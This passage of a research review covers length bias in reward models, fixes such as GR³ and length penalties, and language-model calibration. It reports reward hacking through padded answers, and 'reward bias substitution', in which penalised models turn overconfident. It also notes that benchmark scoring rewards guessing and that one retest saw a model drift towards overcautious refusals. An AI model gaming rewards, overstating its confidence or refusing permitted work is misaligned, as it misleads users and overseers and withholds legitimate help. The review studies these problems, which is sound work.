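Singhal and colleagues concede that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers may be more informative. One of their examples supports this. When asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added several sentences about glass, cups, salt and sand.

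Durrett's later work strengthens the objection. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2, a base model trained only to continue text, with Llama 2 Chat, an aligned version trained further to be a helpful assistant. Earlier studies had found that alignment makes a model's answers less diverse, and Lake and colleagues found the same. Across five answers to the same question, the average overlap in vocabulary was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, where 1 means identical vocabulary.

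However, much of the lost variety had moved into individual answers. Suppose people ask whether coffee is healthy. Of five answers from a base model, two might say yes, two might say no and one might be off topic. An aligned model gives nearly the same answer every time, but that answer covers the arguments on both sides. Lake and colleagues call this a shift from distributional pluralism, or variety across answers, to Overton pluralism, or variety within one answer. Content that appeared in a base-model answer but not in the aligned answer was usually unhelpful.

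On 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, the aligned model's answers were about eleven times as long as the base model's, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's. Some of the difference in ratings may come from GPT-4's preference for long answers. But GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more factual than Llama 2 Chat's, even though they were only a quarter as long. It also rated them less helpful and much less deep.

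Lake and colleagues also found that alignment added little that the base model could not already produce. When its prompt included well-chosen examples and hints about content, a base model wrote answers about as similar to an aligned model's as aligned models' answers are to each other.

These results are compatible with the 2023 study because Lake and colleagues compared a base model with a finished assistant, while Singhal and colleagues looked only at the final stage of training. The first increase in length may add substance even if a later one, like the extra 100 tokens on WebGPT, is mostly padding.

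It is hard to remove the padding without also removing substance. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a model judge's preferences into a part that depends on qualities unrelated to length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that depends on the amount of information, which grows with length. They found that length influenced the judge through the amount of information. Human labels have the same problem because developers tell annotators to choose the more informative answer, which is usually longer, as Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. The data therefore contains a length bias even when annotators follow their instructions correctly.

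### Newer reward models and corrections

Reward models still have length biases in 2026, but some now favor shorter answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can vary in length and still be correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to avoid length bias, preferred the correct answer less often when it was padded, so they could score a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

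These overcorrected models may still reward length elsewhere. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers on a broader benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27. Reward models that score the separate steps of an argument also give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

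The simplest correction subtracts points for each extra character. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) show that this can make a reward model less accurate when the better answer is longer. One model was right on 95.1% of pairs when the better answer was longer but only 77.9% when it was shorter. A length penalty raised the second figure to 85.1% but lowered the first to 93.5%. Shinoda and colleagues instead neutralised fewer than 2% of the model's neurons, choosing those whose activity most closely tracked length and other features of style. Neither figure fell, but the second rose only to 78.0%, so this method avoided the trade-off largely because it changed very little.

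A correction can also appear to work because of how researchers measure it. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) retested a published method that estimates the effect of length on reward across all requests together and subtracts it. On one benchmark, the average size of the overall correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But reinforcement learning compares answers to the same request. In that comparison, the four newest reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Lamparth and colleagues also found that a length penalty can make a model overconfident.

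Fein and colleagues had better results by correcting the reward model's internal activity. They found the direction that separates padded from concise answers and removed it. When the corrected reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The most striking result so far comes from a change to reinforcement learning itself. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, worked with GRPO, an algorithm that generates a group of answers to each request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They argue that subtracting a length penalty fails because a model can then raise its score by writing something short and bad. Their method, GR³, multiplies the reward instead:

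R̂ = R × 1 / (1 + α · ℓ/ℓ̄)

where ℓ is the length of the answer, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group, and α, which they set to 0.33, controls the strength of the correction. A worthless answer with a reward of 0 still gets 0 however short it is. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps about 60%. So if an average-length answer has a reward of 0.8, an answer twice as long needs a reward of about 1.0, the maximum, to match it.

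Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with scores from the same Skywork reward model that had overcorrected on mathematics. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, standard GRPO doubled the mean answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6. GR³ raised the score to 92.8 with a mean length of 1,178 tokens, so the improvement on this benchmark didn't require longer answers. On another chat benchmark, standard GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers and lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9, while GR³ raised the score to 44.1.

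GR³ also shortened answers in mathematics, where no learned reward model was present to favor length. Models write longer answers there because more reasoning slightly raises the chance of a correct answer.

The 2023 experiments used a small model and short training runs, so their exact percentages do not carry over to today's largest systems. As a check, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models with 13 billion parameters, which were only slightly more accurate than the smaller ones. The models that Li and colleagues trained are much newer but still small, with four and eight billion parameters in the chat experiments. Their results show that length bias persists in models newer than Llama-7B, but do not measure how large it is in the leading commercial models.

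## Calibration: whether a model's confidence can be trusted

### What calibration measures

The usual measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten of them, and take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

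ECE = Σₖ (bₖ / n) · |acc(k) − conf(k)|

Here bₖ is the number of answers in group k, n is the total number of answers, and acc(k) and conf(k) are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model copies 100 doses from doctors' notes. It copies 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 45 right, which is 75%, so the gap is 15 points. It copies the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

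A model can have a perfect ECE without its confidence being useful. If it gets half the doses right and always reports 50%, its ECE is zero, but a nurse can't use its confidence to decide which doses to check. Suppose another model also gets half the doses right, but reports 90% confidence on half of all the doses and 10% on the rest, and is right that often in each group. Its ECE is also zero, but nine in ten of its errors are in the low-confidence half. AUROC measures this difference. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 0.9.

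### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar data

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested two early language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on choosing between fixed labels rather than writing text. They took a model's confidence to be the probability it gave to the label it chose.

Desai and Durrett tested the models on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a situation. For each task, they trained the models on one dataset, then tested them on new examples from that dataset and on examples from a second, unfamiliar dataset. In the second task, for instance, they trained the models on questions from the website Quora, then tested them on new Quora questions and on tweets. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE in percentage points, with two common corrections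 applied separately.

| Test data | No correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| MNLI (unfamiliar) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Quora (familiar) | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Twitter (unfamiliar) | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| HellaSWAG (unfamiliar) | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

Without correction, RoBERTa was well calibrated on familiar data but less so on unfamiliar data, especially HellaSWAG, where its accuracy also fell from 82% to 42%. It was still better calibrated than older models on some of the unfamiliar data. On MNLI, for example, ESIM, a much smaller model without RoBERTa's general training on text, had an expected calibration error (ECE) 3.5 times as high as RoBERTa's.

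Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. If two labels have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of 88% without scaling and 73% with a temperature of 2. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so accuracy does too. Temperature scaling worked very well on familiar data but hardly helped on HellaSWAG. The best temperature for RoBERTa was 1.10 on SWAG and 2.77 on HellaSWAG, so a correction fitted to the familiar data was far too weak for the unfamiliar data.

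Label smoothing changes the training instead. Ordinary training pushes the probability of the right label towards 100%. Desai and Durrett set the target at 90% and divided the remaining 10% among the wrong labels. This discourages extreme confidence on all data, which greatly improved calibration on HellaSWAG but worsened it on all three familiar datasets. Someone choosing between the two corrections therefore needs to know how unfamiliar the data will be.

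The 2020 results also suggested that larger models with more general training are not necessarily worse calibrated. But according to *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023), Dan and Roth found in 2021 that smaller models of this kind gave more reliable predictions.

### Explanations as a warning sign

A hospital that pays for access to someone else's model often cannot retrain it. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) built a separate program to predict when such a model is right on a new kind of data. They used "calibration" to mean this yes-or-no prediction, so their results do not show whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

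Ye and Durrett's program starts with an explanation method such as LIME, which hides different words of the input, records how the model's prediction changes, and gives each word an importance score. The program then adds up the scores by type of word, such as proper nouns in the question. If someone asks where Tesla was born and the word "Tesla" barely affected the answer, the answer is probably wrong. A simple classifier learned such patterns from 500 examples of right and wrong answers.

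Ye and Durrett tested the classifier on a RoBERTa model that answers questions about Wikipedia passages. In the hardest test, each passage ended with a distracting sentence that shared many words with the question but contained a wrong answer. The model's own confidence correctly predicted whether its answer was right 62.6% of the time. The classifier did so 63.6% of the time without the explanations and 70.3% with them. The model's answers scored an average of 72.4 out of 100 on the quarter of questions where its own confidence was highest, and 92.3 on the quarter where the explanation-based classifier was most confident.

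On two sets of more ordinary questions, explanations improved the classifier's accuracy by only about one point. A classifier trained on the distractor test did not transfer to those sets, so much of the large gain seems specific to the distractors. The method also takes a lot of computation, because LIME has to run the model many times for each question. *CATfOOD* (2023) points out that the classifier is given only the total importance of broad classes of words. Where it was possible to retrain the model on the same 500 examples, doing so gave better results on two of the three question sets.

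### Calibrate-Then-Act

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), Nikas, Subramani and Mueller say that newer models are still poorly calibrated. They cite Desai and Durrett (2020) in support, although that study found good calibration on familiar data. Their remedy is a training method called DART, which changes only the parts of a model's internal activity that track whether a question is ambiguous. It improved calibration in models from several developers, mainly by reducing overconfidence, with little or no loss of accuracy.

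Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, look at what a model can do with a good estimate of its chances. They study agents, which are models that can take several steps, such as searching or running code, before they answer. Each step may improve the answer but costs time and money. The method has three parts:

1. Estimate the uncertainty. For factual questions, the model states a confidence, and a small statistical program converts it into the success rate that such statements had on questions with known answers.
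2. Put the estimate into the agent's instructions, along with the cost of each action.
3. Let the agent reason about whether to find out more or answer now.

The factual questions came from PopQA, a dataset that includes many obscure facts, and the agent was Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The conversion in the first step cut its ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. Qwen3-8B answered only 22.6% of the test questions correctly from memory, so its average stated confidence before the conversion was probably above 80%. ECE does not measure how well the estimates separate easy questions from hard ones, since a program that reported 22.6% for every question would also have an ECE close to zero.

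For each question, the agent could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. A right answer from memory earned 1, a right answer after retrieval earned a smaller amount γ, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Retrieval is therefore worthwhile when

p(right after retrieval) × γ ≥ p(right from memory)

With retrieval, the model answered 57.8% of the questions correctly. If retrieving halves the reward for a correct answer, it earns 0.578 × 0.5 = 0.289 on average, so the agent should answer directly when its chance of being right exceeds 28.9% and otherwise retrieve. An agent that relied on its own 80% estimate would never retrieve, even with the smallest retrieval penalty in the experiment, where the threshold is about 38%.

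Ding and colleagues first checked whether Qwen3-8B could do this kind of reasoning, using a version of the Pandora's Box puzzle. One of three boxes contains a prize. The agent can pick a box immediately or check boxes first, but each check multiplies the final reward by γ. The best first move depends on the probability of each box. Suppose the probabilities are 4%, 68% and 28%, and γ is 0.2. Picking the likeliest box immediately is worth 0.68. Checking it first is worth 0.2 × (0.68 + 0.32 × 0.875) = 0.19, where 0.875 is the chance that the 28% box holds the prize if the likeliest box is empty. If γ were 0.9, checking first would be worth 0.87, so the agent should check.

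Across 100 such puzzles, the agent followed the best strategy 23% of the time without the probabilities and 94% of the time with them. Some improvement was inevitable, since an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can't know which box to check first. But when Ding and colleagues gave the same agent the probabilities and switched off its step-by-step thinking, it followed the best strategy only 20% of the time, so the probabilities helped only when the model could reason about them.

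Gains on more realistic tasks were modest. On PopQA, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. The agent retrieved slightly more often overall, but concentrated its retrievals on questions where the penalty for retrieving was small.

In the other task, the agent had to answer a question from a data file without knowing the file's format, such as whether commas or tabs separated the values. It could test one feature of the format at a time or just run its code and see whether it worked. A small predictor estimated the format from the file's name. Reinforcement learning without these estimates produced an agent that always tested first, regardless of the reward penalties for testing and running code. Adding the estimates raised the reward after training from 0.259 to 0.268. Both agents found the right answer more than 99% of the time, so the gain came from incurring smaller penalties. It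 was statistically significant when the penalty for running code was no larger than the penalty for a test, but not when it was larger.

Bad estimates can be worse than none. When Ding and colleagues gave the trained agent equal odds for every format, its reward fell to 0.251, slightly below that of the agent trained without estimates. The reward fell to 0.203 when the estimates put 95% probability on a wrong format.

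Ding and colleagues' correction on PopQA depended on labelled questions of the same kind, and they did not test it on unfamiliar ones. Desai and Durrett had found that a correction fitted to familiar data can fail elsewhere. Ding and colleagues also used a single model and made the costs simple multipliers. The question-answering agent could retrieve only once, and its instructions gave the same chance of success after retrieval for every question. An agent working for a hospital would face several sources with different prices and might not know in advance how good each one was.

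### When shorter answers become overconfident

Corrections for length bias can damage calibration. Lamparth and colleagues, who are not part of Durrett's group, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO and a much larger reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained four models at each setting. They then tested the models on factual questions from TriviaQA, asking for the probability that each answer was right, and on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

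| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU unchanged, but the models became less accurate on TriviaQA and more confident in their answers. Training without the penalty barely changed calibration, so RLHF alone was not the cause.

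Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model gives higher scores for several traits that only loosely track quality, including length and a confident tone. If developers stop the language model from gaining reward through length, training pushes it further towards the other traits. In this case, the language model may drop phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" because they take up tokens and reward models tend to score them lower anyway.

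The evidence for the damage is clearer than the evidence for its cause. Accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only four, so most of the extra calibration error came from wrong answers for which the model's confidence stayed too high. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether confident wording earned more reward in their runs, and they tested one language model and one reward model. The effect was also uneven. With the heavier penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29% to 52%. With the lighter one, the changes were at or near the edge of statistical significance.

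Researchers usually test a reward model corrected for length bias on a fixed set of answers written by other models or people. This can show that its scores no longer track length in those answers, but training a language model produces new ones. Suppose one language model hedges more in longer answers, while another hedges equally at any length. Rewarding length indirectly encourages the first model to hedge, so removing that reward makes it sound more confident but doesn't change how confident the second sounds. The fixed test gives the same result in both cases because it uses neither model's answers.

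Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and test answers, and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The outcomes are a clean success, an improvement with a side effect, a harmful substitution and an overcorrection that lowers quality. Any score computed on the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer.

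Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training, and none had reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, including the 2023 length study by Durrett's group, quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others showed that outputs improved but did not check properly for side effects, and the remaining 13 did not measure output quality. None of the 30 studies measured the model's confidence after training. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a retest of the 2023 study's length penalty, in which answer quality still declined late in training and the model drifted towards overcautious refusals.

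Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the outputs that a correction leads to. Developers would use the corrected reward model to train at least two different starting models, or to select the best of many answers from each. They would then report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). This would have caught the TriviaQA problem, but it requires extra training runs. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that it can rule out substitution only for the features that developers measure.

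### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Benchmarks can also encourage unwarranted confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of someone's birthday earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues compare an imaginary Model A, which always says when it is unsure and never makes things up, with a similar Model B that guesses instead. Model B gets the higher score, so developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to build it.

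They trace the underlying errors to the first stage of training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they predict that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the scoring discourages that.

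Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they expect those benchmarks to outweigh any added hallucination tests. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when its chance of being right was above 50%, so it would need good calibration to score well. Their argument establishes the direction of the incentive, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models it explains.

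The reward in Calibrate-Then-Act has the same gap. A wrong answer earns no reward, and the agent cannot decline to answer, so an agent that still doesn't know the answer after retrieving a document loses nothing by guessing.
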